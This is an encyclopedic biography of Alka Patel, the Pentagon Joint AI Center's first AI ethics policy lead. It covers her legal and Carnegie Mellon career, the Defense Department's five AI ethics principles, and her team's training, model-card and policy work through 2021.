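# Alka Patel: career of the Pentagon's first head of AI ethics policy

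## The Pentagon's AI ethics principles and Patel's appointment

Alka Patel is a patent and transactional lawyer from Pittsburgh who led AI ethics policy at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) from January 2020 to October 2021. She was the first person to hold the job, according to a speaker biography that GovExec posted. Martin (2021) reported in *Former DoD AI Exec Alka Patel Named Government and External Affairs VP* that she then became a vice president at the telecommunications company Comcast.

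### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The JAIC was about a year and a half old when Patel arrived. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered its creation in a June 27, 2018, memorandum and had it report to the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2018). Its director, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, came from Project Maven, the department's effort to use AI to sort through what drones and other intelligence sensors collect.

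The center's tasks were to get AI into military use sooner, spread it across the department, and coordinate the AI projects that the armed services were already running. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that March that other offices would handle long-term research while the JAIC focused on putting existing technology into service. Its first projects forecast maintenance problems on H-60 helicopters, helped with the response to wildfires and hurricanes, and looked for intruders on military networks.

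The JAIC also had to coordinate every AI project in the department that cost more than $15 million a year. Shanahan stressed that this gave the center no control over how the services ran or paid for their projects. The center could press them to test their systems rigorously and work within a common governance framework. An ethics lead at the JAIC would therefore depend a good deal on persuading people outside the center.

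### A promise to hire an ethicist

At a press briefing on August 30, 2019, Shanahan announced the job that Patel would later hold. He said the center would hire "someone who has a deep background in ethics" to work with the department's lawyers, and he called the post a top priority. Nextgov's *The Pentagon is looking for an AI ethicist* (2019) placed the announcement in the context of protests by Google and Microsoft employees over their companies' military work. Google had declined to renew its Maven contract in 2018. Shanahan denied that this was related to the new post, but he conceded that the department should explain itself better.

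He also said that ethical questions had seldom come up in Maven, because people were using software to detect and track objects and no weapons were involved. By contrast, the JAIC's plans for fiscal 2020 were closer to combat. Its biggest effort was to be "maneuver and fires", which included target development, swarming systems and faster links between sensors and shooters. Shanahan said that two years earlier he could not have imagined hiring an ethicist.

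By then the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the department's leaders, had spent more than a year on the principles that the new hire would have to apply. The department gave the task to the Board, then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in July 2018. Over 15 months the Board consulted more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments and tested its draft in a classified session and a tabletop exercise, according to its October 2019 report, *AI Principles*. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians also scrutinized the draft to see whether the department could accept it. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Moving to Battlefield as Ethics Weighed* reported that Shanahan was still looking for his ethicist as the Board prepared to vote on October 31.

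The Board attached twelve recommendations, several of them for the JAIC. They called for the center to propose how to make the principles official, sort the department's uses of AI by their ethical, legal and safety risks, assess how well the department was applying the principles, and hold a yearly conference on AI safety. The defense authorization act for 2019 had also required the JAIC's director to help develop ethical and legal policies for AI in military operations, so the center had ethics work to do before anyone held the post.

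### The five principles

The Department of Defense adopted the principles on February 24, 2020. Its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in both combat and office work. The official announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, describes each principle in a sentence but gives no examples. Those are in the supporting document that accompanied the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*.

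"Responsible" means that people exercise judgment and care over AI and answer for how the department develops and uses it. The Board worried that two opposing AI systems might react to each other so fast that a crisis escalates before commanders can step in. It suggested limits on the kind or amount of force a system may use, or several layers of authorization for an operation, and compared these to the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls too far.

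Under the "equitable" principle, the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. For example, if a service chooses whom to promote using machine-learning software trained on past promotion records, the software will repeat any prejudices those records reflect. The Board deliberately avoided the word "fair" because the US military does not seek fair fights. It also considered some bias desirable, since a targeting system should be biased toward enemy combatants and away from civilians.

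"Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its data, design and methods. In practice this mostly means keeping records. The Board recommended datasheets, which record who or what a dataset covers, when and how it was collected, and what assumptions the collectors made. It also wanted logs of who had used a system and for what purpose, so that a tool built for one job is not used for another without anyone noticing.

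A "reliable" system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. The Board's example of a hard case was a decision aid that makes predictions from a constant stream of new data. There may be no known right answer to compare its output with, and checking all the incoming data may not be feasible, so one round of testing before release would not be enough.

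"Governable" systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and operators can disengage or shut down a system that misbehaves. The Board described a system that detects when it is operating outside the conditions it was built for, then either stops or refers the decision back to a human operator. The Board did not require every system to have a complete off switch, noting that some existing weapons cannot be called back after a certain point and that a stricter rule for AI might constrain the department.

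The department changed the Board's wording before adopting it. The Board's draft made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development and use, but the adopted text omits "outcomes". The department also changed "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize" and removed a reference to shutting down systems that show "escalatory" behavior. The Board had asked that technical experts understand the department's AI, and the department strengthened this by extending it to all "relevant personnel". Overall, the adopted text is a little softer than the draft, and both versions rely heavily on open-ended words such as "appropriate".

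The department still had to work out what the principles would require of programmers and contracting officers. Officials at the February 24 briefing said that it would not field AI that failed to meet the principles, but they admitted that more specific guidance was still to come, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). Shanahan wanted contracts to include nonbinding language asking companies how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he said.

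### The appointment

At the same briefing, Shanahan announced that he had filled the post he had promised. He praised the new hire's "right blend of technical, policy, legal, and ethics experience" but would not name her. Within days, Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics* (2020) identified her as Patel, and a JAIC spokesman, Lt. Cmdr. Arlo Abrahamson, confirmed that she was coordinating the work. He called her "a deep thinker" with a strong ethical foundation and said her private-sector experience made her the right fit.

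Abrahamson did not disclose Patel's title or start date. Later sources give different titles, with "Head of AI Ethics Policy" in the GovExec biography and "chief of responsible AI" in FedScoop's *DOD’s AI ethics lead Alka Patel departs*. These appear to be two names for the same job, since both sources connect it with the department's work on Responsible AI, its term for the training, processes and policy meant to put the principles into practice.

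Patel led a two-person policy team inside the JAIC, according to FedScoop's *DOD hires policy team to implement AI principles*. She also led the Responsible Use of AI Subcommittee, which was to bring together people from across the department and the armed services to work out what applying the principles would require. The team was to produce guidance for buying AI, technical safeguards, organizational controls, ways to reduce risk, and training. MeriTalk's *JAIC Hires Alka Patel to Lead AI Ethics* reported that she also advised on other technical and policy questions in the department's adoption of AI. Drafting the principles had taken 15 months, and Shanahan described putting them into practice as the "really challenging part".

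Sources differ on when Patel started. Defense One, citing her LinkedIn profile, reported that she had been on the JAIC's Strategic Engagement and Policy Team since January 2020, and MeriTalk's *DoD’s Responsible AI Chief Alka Patel Steps Down* gives the same month. FedScoop's report on her departure says she joined "just after" the department adopted the principles in late February.

January 2020 is the better date for Patel's start. On the day the principles were adopted, Shanahan spoke of a hire he had already made, and that same week Abrahamson described her as "fully integrated" into the policy team. In her farewell post of October 1, 2021, Patel counted 20 months at the center, which puts her start at the beginning of February 2020, more than three weeks before the adoption. FedScoop also gave the 20-month figure, but it does not fit FedScoop's own account of when she joined. A start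 in the last days of January would fit everything else, though the department did not confirm a date at the time. Shanahan's plan to hire someone dates from 2019, a year sometimes given for the start of her service.

### Ethicist or policy team

Abrahamson did not say whether Patel was the ethicist Shanahan had promised, or whether anyone else on the team had that title. He said Shanahan had always intended to hire a team responsible for the principles and for governance standards. The policy team, he said, consisted of AI experts with a background in ethics as well as policy experience.

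This is hard to reconcile with what Shanahan said in August 2019, when he spoke of filling one position with someone "who is an ethicist" and who would look at more than technical standards. In February 2020 he still spoke of a single hire, but now as "someone to lead our work on implementation of AI ethics principles". That description fits Patel well. She had worked as a lawyer, in banking and at Carnegie Mellon University, and the only post with "ethics" in its name that the news reports listed was a research internship at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The job most likely changed between the promise and the hire because, once the Board had delivered its five principles, the JAIC had less need for someone to reason about what was right than for someone who could turn those principles into contract terms and training courses.

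Lindsey Sheppard, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought a team was the right choice in any case. She told the news site Nextgov that the work required balancing ethics, legal requirements, operational needs and the maturity of the technology. Searching for one person who had mastered all of that and could also succeed in the Pentagon's bureaucracy was "looking for a unicorn", she said, and would leave the post empty. She wanted a cadre of experts with varied skills, a larger group than the two people FedScoop counted. She also wanted them out of the office and among the forces that would use the technology, and hoped they had "a good travel budget".

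Sheppard was pleased that the department had made ethics a priority in its hiring, but she regarded that as only the first step. The second was to give the team real influence over how the department developed and used AI, and she was waiting to see whether the new hires would end up "effectively sidelined within the bureaucracy". She had reason to be cautious, because the JAIC could coordinate the services' AI projects but not run them, and Shanahan was not yet proposing to enforce the principles on contractors.

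## Engineering, patent law, banking and Carnegie Mellon

Before she went to the Pentagon, Patel spent most of her career practicing law for businesses. She did patent and contract work for about fourteen years, then spent three years at Carnegie Mellon University running the operations of a research center that the accounting firm PwC funded. She came to AI ethics near the end of that period, through a Pittsburgh nonprofit and a part-time internship.

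### Engineering and patent law

*Collier resident works toward digital equity* (Funk, 2022) reports that Patel comes from Scott, a suburb southwest of Pittsburgh, and went to the local Chartiers Valley High School. She took a bachelor's degree in materials science and engineering at the University of Pittsburgh, then a law degree and an MBA at Duquesne University, also in Pittsburgh.

Patel's engineering degree mattered for her first legal specialty, patent law, because the US Patent and Trademark Office requires lawyers who represent inventors before it to have scientific or technical training and pass a separate exam. Much of the work consists of drafting claims, the numbered sentences that define what an invention covers, and persuading the office's examiners that the invention is new and not obvious. Patel practiced patent law at private firms for nine years, according to a biography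 that the Thrival Festival, a Pittsburgh innovation and music event, posted in 2019 or later. She advised start-ups, universities and Fortune 500 companies on patents and other technology and intellectual property questions.

### Contracts and privacy at BNY Mellon

She then moved to the bank BNY Mellon, where she became a managing director and senior counsel. She worked for its Treasury Services business, which handles payments and cash management for companies and other banks. Gerson (2018) wrote in *Patel Works To Foster Innovative Business Solutions*, a profile for Carnegie Mellon's staff newsletter, that Patel spent five years at the bank and was a transactional attorney, a lawyer who works on deals rather than lawsuits.

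She mainly drafted and negotiated commercial contracts. She also advised on risk management and privacy, including under HIPAA, the federal law that protects health information. HIPAA can apply to a bank that processes payments for hospitals and insurers, because the paperwork may identify patients.

Carnegie Mellon announced her appointment in January 2017. Counting back from then, she would have joined the bank around 2012 and, if she took no break between the two jobs, started in private practice around 2003. According to the Thrival Festival biography, she also has more than 20 years of industry experience. Her legal jobs and her time at Carnegie Mellon account for about 17 of those years, so she presumably spent a few years in other work that the biography doesn't include.

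All of this was patent and transactional law. The privacy work came closest to technology policy because it applied data rules to a large organization, but she was helping one company comply with existing laws. In 2020, when Shanahan praised his new hire's policy experience, he was probably thinking of what she did after she left the bank.

### The PwC-funded center

Carnegie Mellon and PwC, formerly PricewaterhouseCoopers, announced the Risk and Regulatory Services Innovation Center on January 4, 2017. The center was part of Heinz College, the university's school of information systems and public policy, and was meant to find better ways for businesses to use technology to manage risk and comply with regulations.

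PwC's initial investment was $11 million, including money for a faculty chair and fellowships, and its funding might reach $31 million over five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *PwC Invests $11 Million in New Innovation Center at Carnegie Mellon* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported the same figures. The Pittsburgh public radio station WESA added that the commitment was for three years and that people on both sides hoped to renew it. The $11 million is therefore the safer figure for the center that Patel helped to start, and her own biography uses it. The partnership outlasted its first three years. In July 2022, PwC's *Digital Transformation and Innovation Center* (2022) counted nearly 60 projects finished or in progress, with more than 240 faculty members and students involved since the start.

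Much of the early research concerned auditing, one of PwC's main businesses. Auditors have traditionally checked a sample of a large company's transactions because they cannot look at every one. Software can go through a whole ledger and pick out unusual entries for a person to investigate. PwC's clients had very large sets of accounting data that Carnegie Mellon's researchers were eager to work with.

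The funded projects that Carnegie Mellon University listed are much more varied than the center's original name suggests. Researchers worked on detecting fraud, extracting information from commercial leases, and assessing the privacy and security risks of blockchains. Others studied what a recording of a person's voice can reveal to forensic investigators, and how the public sees police departments.

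The list also includes several projects on fairness and responsible AI, but most of them probably began after Patel left. The university did not date the projects but seems to have listed the newest first, since follow-up phases appear above the work they continue. Three of these projects appear close to or above a study of the costs of working from home, which suggests they date from the pandemic. One on "quality and fairness" in automated predictions appears further down and may be earlier. So the center gave Patel plenty of contact with AI research during her time there, but mostly with AI as a tool for auditors and risk managers.

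The center also helped Heinz College start a course for chief risk officers, the executives who identify and prepare for what could go wrong in a company. PwC staff taught alongside the university's faculty. Patel told Gerson that participants learned to write a risk plan for their organization and to manage and reduce its risks. The first group was finishing in the second week of January 2018. The partners had planned a similar course for chief privacy officers. According to the Thrival Festival biography, Patel herself taught in the university's executive education program, so she had some experience training professionals before she had to do it for the military.

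### Patel's job and Acquisti's

The center's academic head was Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology and public policy who studies the economics of privacy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Acquisti Named Director of New PWC-CMU Innovation Center* (2017) noted his study showing that Social Security numbers were predictable, which came out in 2009, two years before the government changed how it assigned them. The announcement also named Patel as deputy director and listed her specialties as privacy, data security, patents and the strategic analysis of intellectual property.

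Patel managed the center's daily operations and worked with Acquisti to keep the research projects moving. The Thrival Festival biography describes a broader job, in which she led the center's start-up, developed and carried out its strategy, looked after its finances, and was in charge of the sponsor's dealings with faculty teams across the university. The two accounts are compatible, since a new center needs someone to do all of this and its faculty director also has his own research to run. Neither account describes her as conducting the research.

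Dealing with the sponsor must have taken some diplomacy. PwC hoped for its first results in the second quarter of 2017, only a few months after the launch, and Acquisti told WESA that the center would need to balance short exploratory projects with longer, deeper ones. University researchers also want to publish their findings, which a company may prefer to keep from competitors. Acquisti said PwC could still benefit from using a result first or owning related intellectual property. Mike Baccala, who led innovation in PwC's assurance business, said the firm supported publication. Patel was well suited to working out such arrangements because she had handled patents for universities and contracts for a bank.

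She also informally advised students, many of whom were working with a corporate sponsor for the first time. She told Gerson that she helped them "bridge the gap between the technical side and the business side", including by improving their presentations. This prepared her well for the JAIC, where she would have to explain ethical principles to engineers and contracting officers.

### Deputy director or executive director

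Sources from Patel's years at Carnegie Mellon call her deputy director. The university used that title when it announced her appointment in January 2017, and Gerson used it a year later. So did the Thrival Festival biography, which must date from July 2019 or later because it mentions her internship in Montreal. Two sources from 2022, Funk and TribLIVE's *Collier resident appointed to Greater Pittsburgh Chamber of Commerce Board of Directors*, instead call her the center's first executive director.

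She may have been promoted in the second half of 2019, in the last months before she left for the JAIC, but it is at least as likely that "executive director" is a later description of the same job. Carnegie Mellon first called Acquisti "director", but a year later Gerson was calling him "faculty director", and "executive director" is a common title for the person who runs operations alongside a faculty head. The university has also used a third title for similar duties. Carnegie Mellon University's *Suzette Gambone* describes a "Senior Managing Officer" who carries out the center's strategy and oversees its daily work. Deputy director has the best evidence behind it, so it is the better title for Patel unless the university confirms a change.

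The later articles also call the center the Digital Transformation and Innovation Center. Carnegie Mellon University's *About the Center* confirms that it is the same center but gives no date or reason for the change. The Thrival Festival biography still used the old name, and PwC was using the new one by July 2022, so the name changed between mid-2019 and July 2022. By then, PwC grouped the research under artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and risk, and digital operations, and the old name no longer covered all of it.

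Biographies now tend to use the center's new name even for its earlier years. Carnegie Mellon University's biography *Alessandro Acquisti* calls him the first faculty director of the Digital Transformation and Innovation Center, and Columbia Business School's biography of the same title does much the same, although the center still had its original name when he took the post. Where both names appear in accounts of Patel's career, they refer to the same job.

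### Civic posts

Patel had some experience of public policy outside her paid work. She had served on the school board of the Chartiers Valley School District, and by January 2018 she had begun a two-year term on the Pennsylvania Governor's Advisory Commission on Asian Pacific American Affairs. Its volunteer members advise the governor on policies, regulations and legislation that affect those communities, in areas including health, housing, education and employment, according to the University of Scranton's *Dr. Shuhua Fan Appointed to the Pennsylvania Governor’s Advisory Commission* (2017). The commission also works with state agencies on enforcing rules against discrimination in hiring and promotion. Patel told Gerson that much of the work was educating people about the problems Asian Americans faced. The role gave her practice in advising a government, though not on AI.

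### From responsible technology to AI ethics

Her first known post in AI ethics was on the board of the Partnership to Advance Responsible Technology, a nonprofit think tank in Pittsburgh. It aims to bring companies, governments and others together so that people develop and use AI responsibly, according to Technical.ly's *Partnership to Advance Responsible Technology*. Its executive director, Kenny Chen, and business director, Lance Lindauer, had looked for an organization building ethical frameworks for technology and concluded that none existed, even internationally. They recruited a board from law, technology, cybersecurity and ethics to advise them. Technical.ly listed Patel as a member in a profile from about 2019, and the Thrival Festival biography identifies her as board chair.

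The partnership was about 18 months old at the time of that profile. It held workshops on AI for Pittsburgh residents, particularly in neighborhoods where people might lose their jobs to automation, and took part in a United Nations initiative on using AI for good. It was also trying to link Boston, Montreal and Pittsburgh in a research and business network for ethical AI. Its concerns included privacy, security and the biases that software can learn from people. One example was a résumé-screening program that Amazon abandoned after finding it biased against women. The Defense Innovation Board gave a very similar example, of biased promotion software.

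In July 2019 Patel joined the first summer internship program at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit that promotes public understanding of AI ethics. The institute chose 16 interns from more than 130 applicants and let them work remotely and part-time, so she could keep her job in Pittsburgh. Most of the others were students or recent graduates. The institute's *Meet the inaugural cohort of the MAIEI Summer Research Internship!* (2019) described the program as an introduction for "aspiring researchers", so the internship is better evidence of Patel's interest in the field than of existing expertise.

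The institute assigned her to a project called "State of AI Ethics" with five other interns. One of them, Parisa Moosavi, had a doctorate in philosophy and wanted to know whether moral experts should have a special role in designing algorithms. Patel, whose interests were more practical, hoped to draw on AI ethics initiatives around the world to write policies for organizations and advance laws that would make AI's effects on society positive. Her profile also described how businesses mainly pursue profit while technologists pursue precision and speed, a problem she would have recognized from the PwC-funded center. She saw her work as bridging that gap with governance structures that made both sides consider how a technology would affect people.

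The institute introduced its interns on July 8, 2019. Less than eight weeks later, Shanahan announced that the JAIC was looking for an ethicist.

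## What Patel did at the JAIC, 2020 to 2021

The JAIC divided its Responsible AI work into people, processes, partnerships and policy. By early 2021 it had started work in all four areas, according to *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*, a progress report by the center's public affairs staff. Much of this work was still at the pilot stage. Nearly all the published details come from the JAIC or from interviews with its staff, and no one appears to have measured how the work affected the systems the military fielded.

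### The Responsible AI Champions

Patel began by training her own colleagues. In the spring of 2020 she led Responsible AI Champions, a nine-week pilot course for 15 JAIC staff members. The center announced on July 8 that the group had just finished, so the course must have started around early May, about three months after Patel arrived.

The participants worked in areas such as human resources, acquisition, planning and budgeting, and missions, Patel told MeriTalk. Jane Pinelis, who ran the center's testing and evaluation, also took the course. Patel wanted this mix because she thought ethics was everybody's job. She thought many of the principles were matters of good engineering, but that an organization's structure and culture mattered too. For example, a budget officer may decide whether a project can afford more testing, and a contracting officer decides what a supplier has to document.

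She also wanted to avoid a lecture series. Experts from several disciplines taught an initial training and then weekly sessions with case studies and small-group discussions, according to the JAIC (2020). Participants discussed how the principles applied to their own work and how that work could help define the principles. After the course they would teach their colleagues and help turn the principles into engineering practices. Nand Mulchandani, the center's acting director after Shanahan left, also expected them to inform policy decisions.

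The JAIC cited the pilot's "proven initial success" and very positive feedback from the participants. The feedback shows they liked the course, but not whether they worked differently afterwards. Pinelis, who led testing at the center, later said it had tried to build ethics into every part of that work, but she might well have done so without the course.

Making ethics everyone's job risks leaving no one in particular accountable for it. Patel seems to have been aware of this, since she also called for governance structures that would let staff pass difficult questions up to someone with the authority to decide them. The JAIC's progress report doesn't describe any such structure in operation.

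Patel was soon talking to the armed services and other parts of the department about expanding the program. In October 2020 the center taught AI ethics to acquisition and product managers in a separate education pilot, and included the subject in the department's workforce education strategy. Patel planned to launch a Champions pilot for the wider department in spring 2021, but it is unclear whether she did. Shanahan had warned that training the department on AI would take five to ten years.

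### Model cards and testing

The most concrete product under the "processes" heading was a model card, a standard record of how developers built and tested a trained model. Such cards usually also list a model's intended uses and known weaknesses. They complement the datasheets that the Defense Innovation Board had recommended, which describe the data. Both serve the principle of traceability.

The JAIC tried its card on Project Salus, a tool for predicting supply shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic, and wanted every project to use one eventually. But its progress report doesn't describe the contents of the Salus card or state whether anyone changed the tool because of it, so the trial mainly shows that the JAIC could produce a card for one of its own projects.

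Two other tools were still in development in early 2021: a harms analysis, to identify whom a system could hurt and how, and a risk assessment. Patel's team hoped to build these tools, along with checkpoints for using them, into the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for developing AI. Developers already went there for datasets and reusable code, and the JAIC reasoned that they would be more likely to use the ethics tools if these were part of their normal work.

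Pinelis had the harder task of testing whether a system met the principles. She told a government technology conference in August 2020 that ethical requirements are "very qualitative" and that her staff had to turn them into something objective and measurable for each product, according to Route Fifty's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020). Before anyone can test whether a system minimizes unintended bias, for example, someone has to make decisions that are partly ethical: which groups or conditions to compare, what counts as an error, and how large a difference in error rates is acceptable.

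Pinelis called her approach "devsecethops", a play on DevSecOps, the practice of building security into software from the start. Her staff would collect ethical requirements along with requirements from users and security experts, test an algorithm against them, and send the results back to the developer. Once the algorithm was good enough, they would test it with other systems, with its users, and finally in operation. The JAIC had also bought test harnesses, software that lets a supplier submit a model and get results quickly.

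Pinelis said in FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance* that few of the center's programs had matured enough to go through all these stages. Mulchandani complained that people still did much AI testing by hand because there were too few tools, and he wanted companies to make more.

Molloy, a military engineer who had studied the ethics of new technology at the Naval War College, argued in *Project Governance for Defense Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that the JAIC and the services still had to develop a coherent ethical review process. The article came out in November 2021, the month after Patel left. Its argument suggests that the center's model card and planned assessments had not yet become a routine that a project manager elsewhere in the military could follow.

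### Suppliers and allies

The department buys much of its AI from companies, so Patel's team also worked on contracts. Mulchandani said in May 2020 that the department had begun to put the ethical principles into its requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid. Shanahan had suggested nonbinding language of this kind three months earlier. The JAIC was also revising its broader procurement process and held a workshop with the World Economic Forum on how to consider AI ethics when buying technology.

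Patel was concerned that suppliers might have their own principles and procedures. Military planners usually use "interoperability" to mean that radios or software from different makers can work together. About a year after the department adopted its principles, Smith reported for MeriTalk that Patel argued the department and its suppliers needed something similar for their cultures, processes and principles if they were to trust one another.

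In *DoD Incorporating AI Ethics Into Systems Engineering*, Vergun (2021) writes that Patel also thought companies and their employees needed assurance that the military would use their work responsibly, and that they in turn had to build it to ethical standards. The department had a practical reason to offer that assurance after Google withdrew from Project Maven.

In Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021), Patel said two sections of the 2021 defense authorization act could support her team's work. One ordered the defense secretary to set up a board to advise the JAIC on matters including ethics, and the other dealt with ethics in the acquisition of AI.

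The JAIC extended the discussion to other countries when it hosted the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, held online on September 15 and 16, 2020. Twelve nations joined the United States: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Sweden. They discussed ethical principles for military AI and how to apply them during development, according to the JAIC (2020). Patel contributed as the center's ethics lead, and the partnership is sometimes counted among her projects. However, Stephanie Culberson led the center's international AI policy, and Mark Beall, its head of strategy and policy, had spent 18 months on international cooperation.

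She considered the first meeting a success. She told Harper in *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold* that some of the countries already had their own AI principles, others were writing theirs, and they agreed that democratic values should be central to the technology. She next wanted to know whether they could also agree on specific tools or processes. Beall called the gathering "historic". The JAIC was sharing best practices with allies, but Breaking Defense's *13 Nations Meet On Ethics For Military AI* (2020) noted that the Pentagon's implementation of its own principles was "still nascent".

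Outside experts generally welcomed the effort. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Harper that the US military was far ahead of other countries in thinking through the ethics of AI. In *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction* (2020), Lena Trabucco, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, approved of the partnership but expected it to face challenges.

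The partnership grew to 16 nations in May 2021, when Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined. Its first two meetings covered ethics and data preparation, and the third covered recruiting, training and keeping an AI workforce, according to the JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021). The center reported no agreement on the common tools Patel had hoped for.

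### The subcommittee and the delayed guide

Patel's team launched the Responsible AI Subcommittee in March 2020. About 50 people from all the department's major components met monthly through the year to work on policy and governance. This gave Patel regular contact with the services, which she needed because the JAIC could not tell them how to run their projects. The center didn't list any policies the subcommittee completed.

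The department still lacked a guide to applying the principles. In August 2020 the JAIC expected to give employees a detailed one within six months. The guide would cover everything from office software to lethal weapons and give contracting officers and programmers a shared vocabulary. In early 2021 the center was still working on a strategy and implementation guide.

Patel defended the slow pace. "Understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy," she said, at least if the policy was to be meaningful. She had a point, because an instruction to keep "auditable" records achieves little if the people who receive it don't know what an auditor would look for. But people also learn from written guidance, and while they waited for it, each project team had to interpret the principles for itself.

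Patel wanted the guide to give central direction but let the services decide how to follow it, and she wanted the department to update it as people learned more. This approach suited the JAIC's limited authority. It also suited the work, since a maintenance forecast and a targeting system need different tests. But flexible guidance makes it harder to tell whether a service has adapted a rule to its needs or avoided it, so the guide would have to set some minimum that applied to everyone.

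A year after the JAIC hired Patel, the training was the only part of its original plans for her team that had gone through a complete pilot. The department had started putting the principles into its requests for proposals, and the JAIC had tried one documentation tool, but the risk tools and the department-wide guidance were unfinished. This was a reasonable first year for a team that started with two people, though it fell short of what the center had promised.

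### The Hicks memorandum

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave the work more authority on May 26, 2021. In a memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders, she reaffirmed the five principles and applied them to all the department's AI, including autonomous weapons and office software (Department of Defense, 2021). She dated their adoption to February 21, 2020, three days before the department announced it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later rejected "equitable AI", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

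Some of the wording probably came from Patel's team. Hicks wanted the department to apply the principles in its "operating structures and organizational culture" as well as its technology. Patel had used almost the same phrase in the JAIC's progress report a few months earlier.

Hicks set out six tenets:

1. Governance: the department and each of its components need clear policies, oversight, and incentives for people to adopt Responsible AI.
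2. Warfighter trust: the forces need training and a testing system that monitors AI in real time, measures how confident an algorithm is in its output, and collects users' feedback.
3. Product and acquisition lifecycle: the department should manage risks with common tools and processes from the start of a project, including when it buys AI.
4. Requirements validation: Responsible AI should be part of the formal requirements that a system has to meet, including those approved by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military panel that reviews what the forces need.
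5. Ecosystem: the department should work with universities, companies, other agencies and allies, and promote international norms.
6. Workforce: the department should recruit, train and keep people who understand Responsible AI.

The fourth tenet could have had the most practical effect, because a finished system has to meet its formal requirements, while a program manager can overlook a general principle when money or time runs short.

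Hicks made the JAIC the department's coordinator for Responsible AI and created a working council to carry out her orders and write policy for the entire department. Its members were to be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank from the services, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, and offices such as the general counsel, the inspector general and the comptroller. The JAIC would train them with a course based on the Champions pilot, which Patel had first tried on 15 colleagues.

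The council's main product would be the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan with specific actions, timelines and, where possible, ways to measure progress. Hicks gave most of the deadlines in days from the date of her memorandum:

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Offices name their council members | June 9, 2021 (14 days) |
| JAIC trains the council | Within 30 days of that, so July 9 at the latest |
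| Council completes the initial Pathway | August 24 (90 days) |
| Council reports on acquisition | September 23 (120 days) |
| Council presents a plan for developing expert staff | October 1 |
| Council completes the final Pathway | October 23 (150 days) |

This schedule was much faster than Patel's. She had wanted understanding to spread through the department before it issued policy, but Hicks allowed as little as six and a half weeks between the council's training and its first draft. Like Patel, Hicks put training first, but only for the people writing the plan.

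The memorandum was stronger than anything the subcommittee could issue, because it came from the department's second-highest official and assigned work to named offices by fixed dates. But Hicks did not say what would happen to a system that failed to meet the principles or give the JAIC power to stop one, and she left those questions to the Pathway.

From June 22 to July 14, 2021, the JAIC invited companies, universities, nonprofits and individual experts to describe useful tools and services in nine categories, from governance to training and research, according to the JAIC's *Request for Information (RFI) Release* (2021). Patel led a panel on the subject at the department's AI symposium on the day the request opened. After more than a year, her team still needed some of the expertise that Shanahan had first sought in an ethicist. She and Will Roberts, the center's head of acquisition,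 discussed how to bring in experts from the social sciences, humanities and law, according to the JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021).

Patel is "Chief of Responsible AI" in the symposium account but "Head of AI Ethics Policy" in the JAIC's earlier accounts. So the center seems to have changed her title in the first half of 2021, which explains why later biographies differ.

### Ethics, speed and human judgment

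Patel said ethics was not meant to slow the department down. She told FedScoop in the summer of 2020 that ethics might look like an obstacle if rivals put fewer limits on their military AI, and said that a global escalation of autonomy in lethal weapons was one of her main concerns.

Some of her team's methods could well save time. Filling in a model card during a project is easier than reconstructing the details later, and a supplier who gets test results early can fix a fault before the model becomes part of a larger system. Clear ethical standards may also make it easier to work with companies whose employees are wary of the military.

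Still, Pinelis's account of testing suggests that ethics would cause some delay. She said the department would not move toward more ambitious uses of AI until it could measure whether systems followed the principles. Even if waiting for better tests is sensible, a rival that skipped them could field a similar system sooner.

The military was testing AI on aircraft before the JAIC had finished its guide. In December 2020, an AI algorithm helped to steer the radar and navigate a U-2 reconnaissance plane during a flight from Beale Air Force Base in California, according to Defense Daily. That one flight doesn't show that anyone neglected the principles. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the JAIC's director, said in June 2021 that the services developed or led most AI for specific systems. The JAIC concentrated on software to help commanders make decisions and on ensuring that the services kept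 to ethical standards. The pressure to move quickly was therefore probably strongest in programs that Patel's team did not run.

Her claim is most convincing for record-keeping and early testing. It is weaker for weapons, where showing that a system is reliable can take a long time and mistakes can kill people. Patel expected that the JAIC would "most likely make mistakes" and learn from them, which is reasonable for a training course or a model card but dangerous for a weapon.

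She also said that software might show that a model was biased or unsuited to a problem, but a person would make the final decision on whether to go ahead. This commitment is stronger than the principles, which require only "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also limits how fast the department can act, because a person needs time to understand a warning. That person may also be tempted to approve whatever the software recommends.

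In January 2021 Patel said AI's speed was a reason to consider ethics during design. When a system acts faster than its operators can follow, they have little chance to correct it. The Defense Innovation Board had suggested limits on force for the same reason.

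## Departure, Comcast and later work on AI

### Leaving the Pentagon

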